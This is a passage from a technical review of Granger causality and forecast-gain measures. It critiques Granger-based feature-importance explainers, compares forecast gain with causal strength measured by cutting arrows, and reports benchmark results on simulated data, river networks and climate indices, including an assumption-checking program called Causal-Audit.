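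None of this refutes Wang and colleagues. A gradient reflects everything the network does between its first and last matrices, which a weight product leaves out. The Granger results are also hard to compare, because F1 depends on the analyst's threshold for declaring a link and AUROC does not. But the first control also applies to their claim. Their theorem would hold for any accurate forecaster, and none of the rival methods they name reads gradients from a different kind of network, so the experiments do not show that the results depend on using a transformer.

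### Explainers with a Granger-causal objective

A last group of methods uses Granger's definition to train the explanation itself. Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen (2018), in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*, give each feature, or group of features, its own small network, called an expert. The forecast is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, and the weights, which come from an attention mechanism, serve as the importance scores. To make the scores mean something, training involves three steps:

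1. Auxiliary predictors forecast the target from all the experts' internal summaries, and again with each expert's summary left out.
2. The increase in error without expert $i$, divided by the sum of these increases over all experts, becomes the target share for that expert.
3. The training loss combines the ordinary forecast error with the distance between the attention weights and the target shares.

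This method trains a separate predictor without each expert, so it is closer to retraining than deleting an expert's contribution is. It also shares retraining's weakness of assigning no importance to either of two identical inputs.

The extra objective changed the weights. In a forecast of demand for medical prescriptions in England, the squared correlation between the weights and the target shares was 0.84 with the objective and 0.19 without it, while percentage error rose from 33.1 to 33.9. In a classifier of cancer types from gene activity, the medical literature supported all ten of the top gene–cancer associations with the objective and two without it. It also supported all ten from a random forest. A gene can be associated with a type of cancer without contributing to it.

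Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, extended the approach to any trained model. They mask one feature at a time, usually by replacing it with zero or its average, and record how much the model's loss rises. A second network learns to predict these rises from the input, so it can explain new cases before their outcomes are known.

They justify the word "causal" by checking Granger's two assumptions, that the inputs include every relevant variable and that the cause comes before the effect. In general, nobody can verify these from observational data, but they argue that both hold here because the effect is the model's output, which is computed after its inputs and from nothing else. This is correct, but it would also make Granger's definition unnecessary. The definition exists for cases in which no one can intervene, and here anyone can change an input and run the model again.

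The score, however, compares the output with the true outcome. Suppose a model forecasts 2, forecasts 0 when the feature is masked, and the outcome is 1. The squared error is 1 both times, so the feature scores zero, although masking it moved the output by 2. The score is wrong here as a measure of what drives the output. Using it to measure what drives the outcome requires the assumptions about the world, which the argument about the program does not supply. In the example where a hidden series drives both X and Y, masking X raises the best forecaster's squared error from 1.5 to 2.0, so X gets a high score even though it has no influence on Y. The method does measure how much a feature contributes to one particular model's accuracy, which is useful for debugging that model.

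*Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2020) presents PRoFILE, a method that trains a second network alongside the model to estimate the model's loss from the input alone. A feature's score is the change in this estimated loss when the feature is masked, rather than a change in loss measured against the outcome. One version of the estimator learns only to rank cases by loss, so differences in its output do not measure the size of a forecast gain.

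They also give a bolder justification, writing that Granger's assumptions hold because the input "contains all relevant variables required to predict the target" and comes before the target in time. This is a claim about the target itself, and their own demonstration contradicts it. The input there is an image of a handwritten digit, and the target is which digit it is. The writer chose the digit before writing it, so the target came first and caused the pixels. Erasing some of the pixels can change the model's answer from 2 to 9, as it does in the paper, but it doesn't change which digit the person wrote.

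Both papers test their explanations by masking the highest-scoring features and measuring how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. PRoFILE beat its rivals on every benchmark, and CXPlain beat most of its rivals. These results are evidence that the methods identify the features a model relies on, which is all the tests could detect.

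## Why the size of the forecast gain is not the strength of the influence

Even when every condition of the theorem holds and a positive forecast gain correctly indicates that X acts on Y, the theorem doesn't imply that a larger gain means a stronger influence. The gain also depends on how much of X's information about Y the other inputs already contain, and a strong influence can increase that amount.

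### Copying with errors

In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) add errors to the system in which two series copy each other's last value exactly. X and Y are series of zeros and ones. At each step, each series copies the other's last value correctly with probability $1-e$ and incorrectly with probability $e$.

A forecaster with the past of X knows $X_{t-1}$, so its best guess of $Y_t$ is wrong with probability $e$. A forecaster with only the past of Y must rely on $Y_{t-2}$, which X copied and Y then copied back. This guess is wrong if exactly one of the two copies failed, which has probability $2e(1-e)$. The expected log loss of a yes-or-no forecast with error probability $q$, measured in bits, is the binary entropy $h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$. The transfer entropy is therefore

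$$T_{X\to Y} = h(2e(1-e)) - h(e).$$

| Error rate $e$ | Forecast gain from X (bits) | Rise in the probability that Y is 1 when someone switches X from 0 to 1 | Strength by cutting the arrow, explained below (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.40 | 0.119 |
| 0.1 | 0.211 | 0.80 | 0.531 |
| 0.01 | 0.060 | 0.98 | 0.919 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.989 |

As the link from X to Y fails less often, setting X gives almost complete control over Y, but the forecast gain falls towards zero because X can be predicted almost perfectly from Y's past. When the link fails 1% of the time, a forecaster without X is right 98% of the time, and adding the past of X raises this to 99%. Ranking links by forecast gain would put a link that fails 30% of the time above this one.

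A low error rate also makes the influence harder to detect. A recording of 200 steps contains 400 copies, and at an error rate of 0.001 there is a 67% chance that all of them are correct. A recording without errors looks like exact copying, which no analysis can distinguish from two series that do not interact.

In a continuous version, X and Y have variance 1, and each equals $\sqrt{1-v}$ times the other's last value plus normal noise of variance $v$. Adding the past of X to the forecast of Y lowers the error variance from $v(2-v)$ to $v$. Under log loss, the gain stays at about half a bit as $v$ shrinks. Under squared error, the gain is $v(1-v)$, so it falls from 0.09 at $v = 0.1$ to 0.0099 at $v = 0.01$, while the coefficient $\sqrt{1-v}$ rises from 0.95 to 0.995.

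### Cutting the arrow

Janzing and colleagues propose to treat an arrow as a wire that carries the value of X to Y. To measure its strength, one cuts the wire and feeds the loose end at Y with random values drawn from X's overall distribution. They choose that distribution because it is all that someone with access only to the wire could observe. The strength is the distance between the original distribution and the one after the cut. If Z stands for Y's other direct causes, it is

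$$\mathfrak{C}_{X\to Y} = \sum_{x,y,z} p(x,y,z)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y\mid x,z)}{\sum_{x'} p(y\mid x',z)\,p(x')}.$$

Leaving X out of an optimal forecast of Y from X and Z gives the same formula with $p(x'\mid z)$ in place of $p(x')$, which is the difference between conditional and marginal replacement. A forecast without X can still use what Z reveals about X, but once the wire is cut, that information no longer helps predict Y. In the noisy-copy system, $X_{t-1}$ is the only direct cause of $Y_t$, so cutting the wire makes $Y_t$ a fair coin toss. The strength is therefore $1 - h(e)$, as shown in the last column of the table.

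Their example is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who also ask for it more often. Suppose that half the population is old, and that 90% of the old and 10% of the young get vaccinated. The vaccine lowers the risk of infection from 20% to 2% for the young and from 20% to 15% for the old. A forecaster who knows only that someone is young predicts a risk of 18.2%, because few young people are vaccinated. If a clinic gave the same number of doses to people at random, the risk for the young would be 11%. With these invented numbers, leaving vaccination out of the forecast increases the loss by 0.011 bits, while the strength by cutting is 0.028 bits.

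Janzing and colleagues prove that the strength of X's influence on Y equals the forecast gain, given Y's other direct causes, plus a term that is never negative. With optimal forecasters and no hidden common causes, the gain can therefore be smaller than the strength but not larger. The two are equal if X is independent of the other causes. In the earlier example with error variances of 1.16 and 1.00, both are 0.074 nats. If another direct cause of Y predicted 90% of X's variance, the gain would fall to 0.008 nats, but the strength would stay at 0.074.

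### Conditions for a measure of strength

They ask five things of any measure:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without them still satisfies the causal Markov condition.
- If the whole graph is a single arrow from X to Y, its strength is the mutual information between X and Y, meaning the reduction in expected log loss for Y from learning X.
- The strength depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes. This is called *locality*.
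- The strength is at least as large as the information that X adds about Y once Y's other direct causes are known.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every subset of it.

Transfer entropy fails on the noisy copy because locality makes it irrelevant where $X_{t-1}$ got its value, so the strength must be the same as for a single arrow, $1 - h(e)$. This argument depends mainly on locality, which a reader who wants to know what X adds to Y's history has no reason to accept. Janzing and colleagues do not insist on locality either, and write that the right measure may depend strongly on its purpose.

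Janzing and colleagues' measure of causal strength is a limited guide to intervention. If Y copies X exactly, but X is 1 only once in a thousand steps and 0 otherwise, the strength is 0.011 bits, although anyone who can set X controls Y completely. The measure depends on how much X usually varies. They prefer it to one based on the largest possible effect because rare inputs are hard to learn about from limited data.

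An arrow can also have zero strength because other arrows back it up. If three components copy one signal and Y takes the majority value, cutting any one arrow into Y changes nothing, so each has zero strength, but the three together have a strength of one bit. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) therefore warns against reading an arrow's strength as a contribution to the target.

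### How information flow differs

Ay and Polani call their intervention-based measure of influence information flow. To compute it, the analyst sets Z to some value, then sets X at random with the probabilities it would have after that intervention on Z, and measures how much Y reveals about X:

$$\sum_{z}p(z)\sum_{x} p(x\mid do(z))\sum_y p(y\mid do(x,z))\log_2\frac{p(y\mid do(x,z))}{\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid do(z))\,p(y\mid do(x',z))}.$$

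The result depends on what the analyst imposes. In the noisy-copy system, imposing nothing gives $1 - h(e)$, the same as cutting the arrow. Imposing the past of Y gives exactly the transfer entropy, because setting $Y_{t-2}$ nearly determines $X_{t-1}$. Ay and Polani's value of one bit for exact copying holds only when the analyst imposes a single step of the past, and imposing more steps gives zero. Janzing and colleagues object more generally that if X is a copy of Z, imposing Z leaves no variation in X to measure.

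### Inputs that never occur

Cutting an arrow can produce combinations of causes that do not exist in the data. In an example from Ay and Polani, X and V both copy the same coin toss, and Y copies X. In a second version, Y copies X only when X and V agree, and is otherwise set by a separate coin toss. Since X and V always agree, the two versions produce identical recordings. The information flow from X to Y with V set by intervention is 1 bit in the first version and 0.31 bits in the second. Cutting the arrow from X to Y gives 1 bit and 0.42 bits. No recording can show which version's strength is right, a limit that Janzing and colleagues acknowledge for their own measure.

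The same problem arises for feature importance. Because retraining importance depends on the correlation between a feature and the other inputs, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, modify it to measure what the importance would be if the feature were independent of the others. *Feature Importance* (2023) points out that if the feature is perfectly correlated with the others, any confidence interval for this quantity would be infinitely long, and concludes that the data do not identify it. That seems a better answer than the zero that retraining gives. But *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that whether importance should ignore correlation depends on what one wants it to capture.

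Engineers who apply the cutting measure to a trained forecaster have to average its forecasts over many random replacements of X before scoring them. In the noisy-copy system with an error rate of 0.01, this gives the correct 0.919 bits, whereas scoring each replacement separately, as permutation importance does, gives 3.25 bits. The forecaster must also have learned to use X. At an error rate of 0.001, a forecaster that relies on $Y_{t-2}$ instead loses only 0.009 bits, so training may well produce such a forecaster, and randomising X would then have no effect on its forecasts.

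Even the choice of random values is open to dispute. Shao, Logothetis and Besserve (2022), in *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events*, study short bursts of brain activity, in which one region's signal changes abruptly and drives another. Replacement values taken from the same moment in other bursts contain the burst too. Suppose that Y is X plus noise of variance 1, and that a burst raises the mean of X from 0 to 5 while its variance stays at 1. The strength by cutting is 0.35 nats both before and during the burst. Shao and colleagues draw the replacements from before the burst, which would give 6.6 nats during it. Their measure instead reflects how much the burst affected Y, and it requires the analyst to choose a reference period.

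### Removing or randomising basketball players

Makansi and colleagues compute their scores by removing neighbours from the input, and they cite the argument of Janzing and colleagues as a caution about this method. They therefore repeated the basketball analysis with their Trajectron++Edge forecaster, replacing each removed player with a random player from another game and averaging over several such replacements. The Shapley values changed little and supported the same conclusions. They kept removal as their main method because it takes less computation.

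This is weak evidence that the difference between randomising a feature and forecasting as well as possible without it is unimportant, because both versions only change the input of one trained network. A forecaster retrained without one player could infer much of that player's movement from the other nine and the ball, and the experiment didn't include such a forecaster. For this model and dataset, though, the scores depended little on how the researchers ablated a player.

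### When the forecast gain is the right number

Barrett and Barnett (2013), in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, defend the size of the gain with this distinction, which came up again later in the neuroscience dispute. They add that, unlike a coefficient, the gain doesn't change when someone rescales a series. Strength by cutting has this property too. When the past of one series fully determines a second, they argue that a gain of zero from the second is correct because it has no independent influence. This is true of the second series' variation in the recording, but a gain of zero doesn't show what would happen if someone set that series to a new value.

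For some decisions, the forecast gain is what matters. Suppose a bookmaker pays double for each correct bet on the next value of Y, and a gambler splits all their money between the two outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, which maximises long-run growth. *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing* (Permuter, Kim and Weissman, 2009) proves that extra information raises the growth rate by its directed information, which here is the transfer entropy per bet. In the noisy-copy system with an error rate of 0.1, the gambler's money typically grows by a factor of 1.25 per bet without the record of X and 1.44 with it. At an error rate of 0.001, the factors are 1.97 and 1.98, so the record adds very little even though X controls Y almost completely. For investments in general, directed information is only an upper limit on the increase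 in the growth rate.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *value of information*, what a decision-maker gains by observing a variable before acting, from *value of control*, what they gain by being able to set it. In the noisy-copy system, someone who receives a prize whenever Y is 1 would benefit greatly from setting X, which would raise their chance of winning from 50% to 99.9% at the lowest error rate. In the first example of the section on hidden common causes, observing X helps a forecaster, but setting it has no effect on Y.

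A ranking by forecast gain is therefore useful for deciding which data to collect to improve a forecast. The analyst should compute the gains relative to the series already available, using the loss that matters for the decision, and recompute them after adding each series, because it can make another redundant. The ranking does not show which variable to change. In the study of food crises described earlier, the top-ranked feature had no detectable effect and the lowest-ranked one did. Choosing a variable to change requires an estimate of how far Y would move if that variable changed by a feasible amount, from an experiment or a causal model with defensible assumptions.

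## How often the assumptions fail: tests against known causes

A forecast gain is evidence of influence only if several assumptions hold, but there appears to be no count of how often they fail in practice. Such a count would be hard to make because a recording alone does not reveal whether an unrecorded series drives two recorded ones. Ruiz, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Audit*, write that hidden common causes cannot be tested for directly in observed data, and that systematic checks of assumptions before an analysis remain rare. Seven of the nine representative methods that Butler and colleagues compare, including linear and neural Granger causality and transfer entropy, nevertheless assume no hidden common causes.

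Researchers have measured how much less accurate methods become when an assumption fails. These tests need data with known causes, which come from simulations or physical systems such as rivers.

### Thirty-three violations in simulated data

*TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten methods recover causal graphs from simulated data, in about 30 million runs. The simulated systems had five or seven series of 250 or 1,000 steps, with linear influences and delays of up to three or four steps. The simulations violated 33 assumptions, one at a time, at five levels of severity. The violations included hidden common causes, cancelling influences, measurement noise, missing values and changing coefficients.

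The error score is the number of wrong arrows, missed or false, divided by the number of true arrows. Zero is perfect, and a method that reports no arrows scores 1. Each method ranks the possible arrows, and the researchers used whichever cut-off gave the lowest error. An analyst who doesn't know the true graph can't choose the cut-off this way, so errors in practice would be larger.

| Method | Arrows with their exact delays | Summary graph |
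|---|---|---|
| VARLiNGAM | 0.408 | 0.334 |
| Granger-style regression | 0.424 | 0.330 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.445 | 0.365 |
| cross-correlation | 0.582 | 0.453 |
| PCMCI | 0.601 | 0.447 |

The Granger-style regression predicts each series from the past of all of them, as in a linear full test. VARLiNGAM fits the same regression but also models instantaneous effects. DYNOTEARS searches for the whole graph at once by numerical optimisation. Cross-correlation ranks pairs by the correlation between one series' past and the other's present.

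The regression was the best single method on summary graphs, though its lead over VARLiNGAM was negligible. It made 3.3 errors for every ten true arrows, compared with 4.5 for cross-correlation, which is a modest improvement given that the regression conditions on everything else.

The result also depended on whether the regression ranked arrows by p-value or by the size of the coefficient. The better setting scored 0.424 on arrows with exact delays, and the two settings averaged 0.515, so the other must have scored about 0.61, worse than cross-correlation.

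When the regression's lag window was two steps too short, its error rose to 0.782 on exact delays and 0.636 on summary graphs. Part of this rise was unavoidable, because the window excluded half or two thirds of the possible delays. Cross-correlation had errors of 0.814 and 0.679 under the same restriction, so the regression lost most of its advantage. A window two steps too long did much less harm, with errors of 0.467 and 0.358.

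**Hidden causes and shared noise.** The next table gives errors for some of the violations, averaged over the five levels of severity.

| Violation | Granger-style, exact delays | Granger-style, summary graph | Cross-correlation, summary graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden causes that act within one step | 0.053 | 0.040 | 0.281 |
| a hidden cause that acts with delays | 0.456 | 0.355 | 0.703 |
| both | 0.530 | 0.417 | 0.708 |
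| same random disturbances in every series | 0.407 | 0.352 | 0.533 |
| same measurement noise in every series | 0.395 | 0.315 | 0.500 |
| both kinds of shared noise | 0.985 | 0.900 | 0.853 |

The hidden causes in the first row had no memory and affected all their series in the same step, so no series contained early information about another, and the regression made almost no errors. The hidden causes in the second row could affect one series before another, which produces false links. Some of the links counted as false may have been real but indirect, since the recorded series could also drive the hidden one.

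The bottom row is the most worrying, because real recordings probably violate several assumptions at once. Each kind of shared noise alone produced an error of 0.3 to 0.4, but when they were combined, the regression did barely better than reporting no arrows. Stein and colleagues tested only two combinations of violations and caution against reading much into them.

Comparing the rows does not show which assumption matters most, because the violation levels do not reflect how severe each violation usually is in real data. The researchers set the levels separately for each violation, from one that slightly harmed cross-correlation to, where possible, one that reduced it to guessing. Comparing methods on the same violation is fair, but their ranking can change with the number of series. With shared disturbances, the regression's error on summary graphs rose from 0.324 with five series to 0.482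 with twelve, while VARLiNGAM's fell from 0.318 to 0.205.

The methods' scores differed less with nonlinear influences. When the researchers replaced some or all of the linear influences in the five-series systems with smooth random curves, the linear regression scored 0.336 on summary graphs and the best nonlinear method, NTS-NOTEARS, scored 0.334.

To violate faithfulness, the researchers let one series act on another both directly and through an intermediate series, and adjusted the weights until the two effects cancelled. The intermediate series kept its own noise, so a full test could in principle still find both routes. They left harder cases, exclusive-or and deterministic systems, for later work. To violate stationarity, they redrew the coefficients four times during a recording, or replaced the entire graph up to five times. Ruiz and colleagues, describing what seems to be an earlier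 version of the study, report that methods like PCMCI tolerated moderate change over time but did badly with hidden common causes, while methods like DYNOTEARS showed the opposite pattern. Each method tended to cope up to some level of severity and then fail abruptly.

Stein and colleagues did not test feedback or slow sampling, although slow sampling can create, hide or reverse a link. They argue that a system may contain loops at one time scale and none at another, so there is no single correct graph to score against.

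An ordinary Granger F-test can do far worse than the regression above, even without hidden causes. *Composable Causality* (Ferdous and Gani, 2026) applied one to linear systems of four, six or eight series, with 1,000 steps each. The F-test found 65% of the true arrows, but 67% of the arrows it reported were false. PCMCI also found 65% of the true arrows, but only 12% of the arrows it reported were false. The graphs included instantaneous arrows, which both methods probably missed. Ferdous and Gani attribute the F-test's false arrows to indirect influence, which suggests that the test was pairwise.

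### Rivers, test rigs and brain recordings

River networks are real systems with known causal links, because water flows downstream. For *CausalRivers*, Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues (2025) collected five years of discharge records, which measure the volume of water passing per second, at 15-minute intervals from 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. They drew arrows from upstream to downstream stations using agency records, remote sensing and Wikipedia, and checked every arrow by hand. Because the full graphs are too large for most methods, they also provide tools for sampling small groups of stations. Weather is a hidden common cause throughout, since rain can fall on several rivers at once. They found that simple strategies, such as pointing every link from the smaller river to the larger, can work well where established methods perform poorly.

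*TCD-Arena* includes a test on 500 groups of five stations from this benchmark, scored on the summary graph:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| average of the ten methods' graphs | 0.659 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.715 |
| Granger-style regression | 0.761 |
| cross-correlation | 0.798 |
| PCMCI | 0.978 |

The Granger-style regression made about three errors per group of five connected stations. Such a group usually has four arrows, so an empty graph would make four errors. Stein, Penzel and colleagues note that the regression was the most robust method both in the original river study and in their own simulations. But two individual methods beat it in this sample, and its lead over cross-correlation was small.

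Averaging the methods' graphs helped here, but links that several methods agree on are not always more likely to be correct. In *AutoCause*, Ruiz, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2026) ran four methods on 145 datasets and counted how many found each link. On simulated data, links that most methods found were correct more often than links that only one found. This was not true for 30 groups of Bavarian stations, perhaps because rain causes the same errors in all the methods.

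*AutoCause* also objects that the river map leaves out shared rainfall, snowmelt and reservoir operations, so an inferred link can count as an error even when it reflects a real connection. For rainfall, the scoring seems right if the question is causal, because pouring water into one river would not raise a neighbouring one. But if a reservoir operator watches one gauge and releases water upstream of another, the flow at the first gauge does influence the flow at the second, and the map omits that link.

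Laboratory rigs avoid this ambiguity. *The Causal Chambers* (2024) describes two of them, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel. In one configuration of the wind tunnel, a controller adjusts the fans to hold the pressure steady, and this kind of regulation can hide influence from a forecast. The method tested on the wind tunnel's time series was PCMCI+, a version of PCMCI that includes instantaneous effects, so those results do not measure the accuracy of Granger causality.

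Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, used two of these systems to test a different way of inferring causes from forecasts. Some large pretrained forecasters accept a planned future path for an input, such as a price or a dose, so users can compare the forecasts for two plans and treat the difference as the input's effect. Bai simulated data in which the true effect of X on Y was 1 and used the forecasters to estimate it from two kinds of history. In one, a third series Z drove both X and Y, and in the other X varied at random. A forecaster that estimated the effect correctly would give 1 in both cases.

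With Z hidden, the forecasts were higher after the first kind of history, by an average of 0.77 for Chronos-2 and 0.62 for TiRex-2. Hidden common causes can make this error unavoidable. When the forecasters also received Z, including its future values, the difference should have been zero, but it was 0.40 for Chronos-2 and 0.77 for TiRex-2. On the physical rigs, whose controls had been set at random, the forecasters made the opposite error, and their responses to a change in the input were two to five times too small.

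Bai then trained the models further on simulated series that included interventions. The most successful training method reduced the difference by 52% to 61% and raised forecast error by only 1% to 3%. Two forecasters can therefore be almost equally accurate but predict very different effects from an intervention.

The evidence from brain recordings is less direct. The review *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging* describes an experiment that combined this kind of imaging, which tracks blood flow, with magnetoencephalography, which tracks the brain's magnetic fields. It calls the results promising for Granger causality. However, they show only that two kinds of recording agree, and a common cause in the brain could produce a false result in both. According to the review, brain stimulation now makes a rigorous test feasible.

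Stimulation is also an imperfect way to establish the true causes. In optogenetics, researchers make neurons sensitive to light so that a flash can switch them on. Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, point out that a wide beam usually triggers several neurons at once, so if another neuron then fires, any of them may have caused it. *Identification of interacting neural populations*, another review, takes the strict view that Granger causality provides no evidence of causation unless there is reason to think hidden common causes are highly improbable, as when an experimenter sets X at random.

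### Errors in the answer key

Wrong or incomplete labels in a benchmark can change how it ranks methods. Lade and colleagues found an example in their own climate test. The test used monthly values of six climate indices from 1962 to 2024, and its labels were links that climate researchers had described. At first these included links in both directions between a sea-temperature index of El Niño and the Southern Oscillation Index. The two indices track the same phenomenon with opposite signs, so neither causes the other. But two noisy records of one signal help to predict each other, and when a Granger test linked them, the labels counted both links as correct.

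Lade and colleagues removed these labels and scored the methods again by AUROC:

| Method | Original labels | Corrected labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| pairwise Granger test | 0.819 | 0.605 | −0.214 |
| linear bottleneck with several lags | 0.813 | 0.617 | −0.196 |
| tuned Lasso | 0.799 | 0.630 | −0.169 |
| Mamba weight product | 0.792 | 0.864 | +0.072 |
| PCMCI | 0.771 | 0.704 | −0.067 |
| tuned Ridge | 0.729 | 0.617 | −0.112 |

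The Granger test fell from first place to last, while the weight product, which had come last on a simulated system with unambiguous causes, rose from fourth to first.

The paper says that two of six labels were removed, which would leave four, but it lists three. The scores confirm that three remained. Six indices form 30 ordered pairs, and AUROC compares every labelled pair with every unlabelled one. The scores in the first column fit 144 comparisons (6 labelled × 24 unlabelled pairs), and those in the second fit 81 (3 × 27). A third label must therefore have been removed, so the duplicated signal may not explain the whole change.

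With so few labels, the corrected ranking isn't reliable either. The Granger test won 49 of the 81 comparisons and the two methods just above it won 50, so its last place depends on a single comparison. Lade and colleagues warn against treating either ranking as evidence of causal discovery. On another weakly labelled dataset, daily returns of ten US sector funds, the Granger test scored 0.498, about the same as guessing. Lade and colleagues now attach a card to each label that marks it as causal, definitional, a proxy or uncertain, so that others can see how a ranking changes without the doubtful labels.

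Simulated benchmarks have correct labels, but the variance of each series can reveal the causal order. When each series adds its own noise to what it receives from its causes, variance tends to increase from cause to effect. Ferdous and Gani tested a simple control that sorted the series by variance, assumed that instantaneous influence ran from low to high, and then fitted a regression. It had an F1 score of 0.93, compared with 0.99 for DYNOTEARS, the best method. After they rescaled every series to the same variance, the scores fell to 0.81 and 0.82. The Granger test's F1 stayed at about 0.43 because rescaling does not affect the test. River data can reveal the causal order in a similar way, because flow usually increases downstream.

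### Checking the assumptions before the analysis

*Causal-Audit* is a program that tries to warn an analyst before a method produces a misleading graph. It works in three stages:

1. It runs statistical tests for trends and abrupt changes, irregular sampling, strong memory, nonlinearity and possible signs of hidden common causes.
2. It converts the results, apart from those on nonlinearity, into four risk scores. Each is an estimated probability that a given method will fail.
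3. It recommends PCMCI+ or a Granger regression, or advises against using either. Its rule treats a false causal claim as much more costly than an unnecessary refusal.

Strong memory matters because successive values repeat much of the same information. Ruiz and colleagues estimate the effective number of observations as

$$T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{T}{1 + 2\sum_{\ell \ge 1}\rho(\ell)},$$

where $\rho(\ell)$ is the correlation between values $\ell$ steps apart. If each day's temperature keeps 90% of the previous day's deviation from average, a year of readings is worth only about 19 independent ones. A test that assumes 365 would report too many links. A Granger regression that includes enough of the target's own lags already accounts for much of this, so the danger is greatest for tests that leave them out.

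The test of the program used 500 simulated processes from ten families of assumption violations. The risk scores separated failures from successes well, with AUROC above 0.95. Among the datasets for which the program recommended a method, false positives were 62% lower. It advised against analysis in 78% of severe cases and recommended a method in the other 22%. The standard for success was low, since a method failed only if its false positive rate exceeded 50% or it missed more than 80% of the true links.

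On 21 datasets from two other benchmarks, every decision was consistent with the properties that the benchmarks specify. This suggests that the program detects the violations it was designed for, but it does not show that the recommended methods found the right graphs. The later *AutoCause* paper reports fixing a defect in the audit code that had suppressed its responses to nonlinearity and seasonality. For seasonal data, the program now advises removing the seasonal pattern instead of refusing.

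The audit's weakest part is its check for hidden common causes, which relies on two indirect signs: inputs that are nearly copies of one another and fitted coefficients that change over time. Neither sign appears in the first example of the section on hidden common causes, where a series Z without memory affects X one step before it affects Y. The correlation between any two inputs to the forecast is at most 0.5, which inflates the variance of a coefficient by a factor of only 1.33, and analysts usually worry at 5 or 10. The coefficients also stay constant. The audit would find nothing wrong, although the F statistic for the false link is about 66 with 200 time steps.

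*CausalRivers* and *TCD-Arena* also both cite work on scoring a method by whether it gives compatible graphs for different subsets of the recorded series. Contradictory graphs would show that something is wrong, but compatible graphs are weaker evidence that the method is right. In the example with Z, a pairwise Granger test would find the same false link from X to Y in every subset that contains both.
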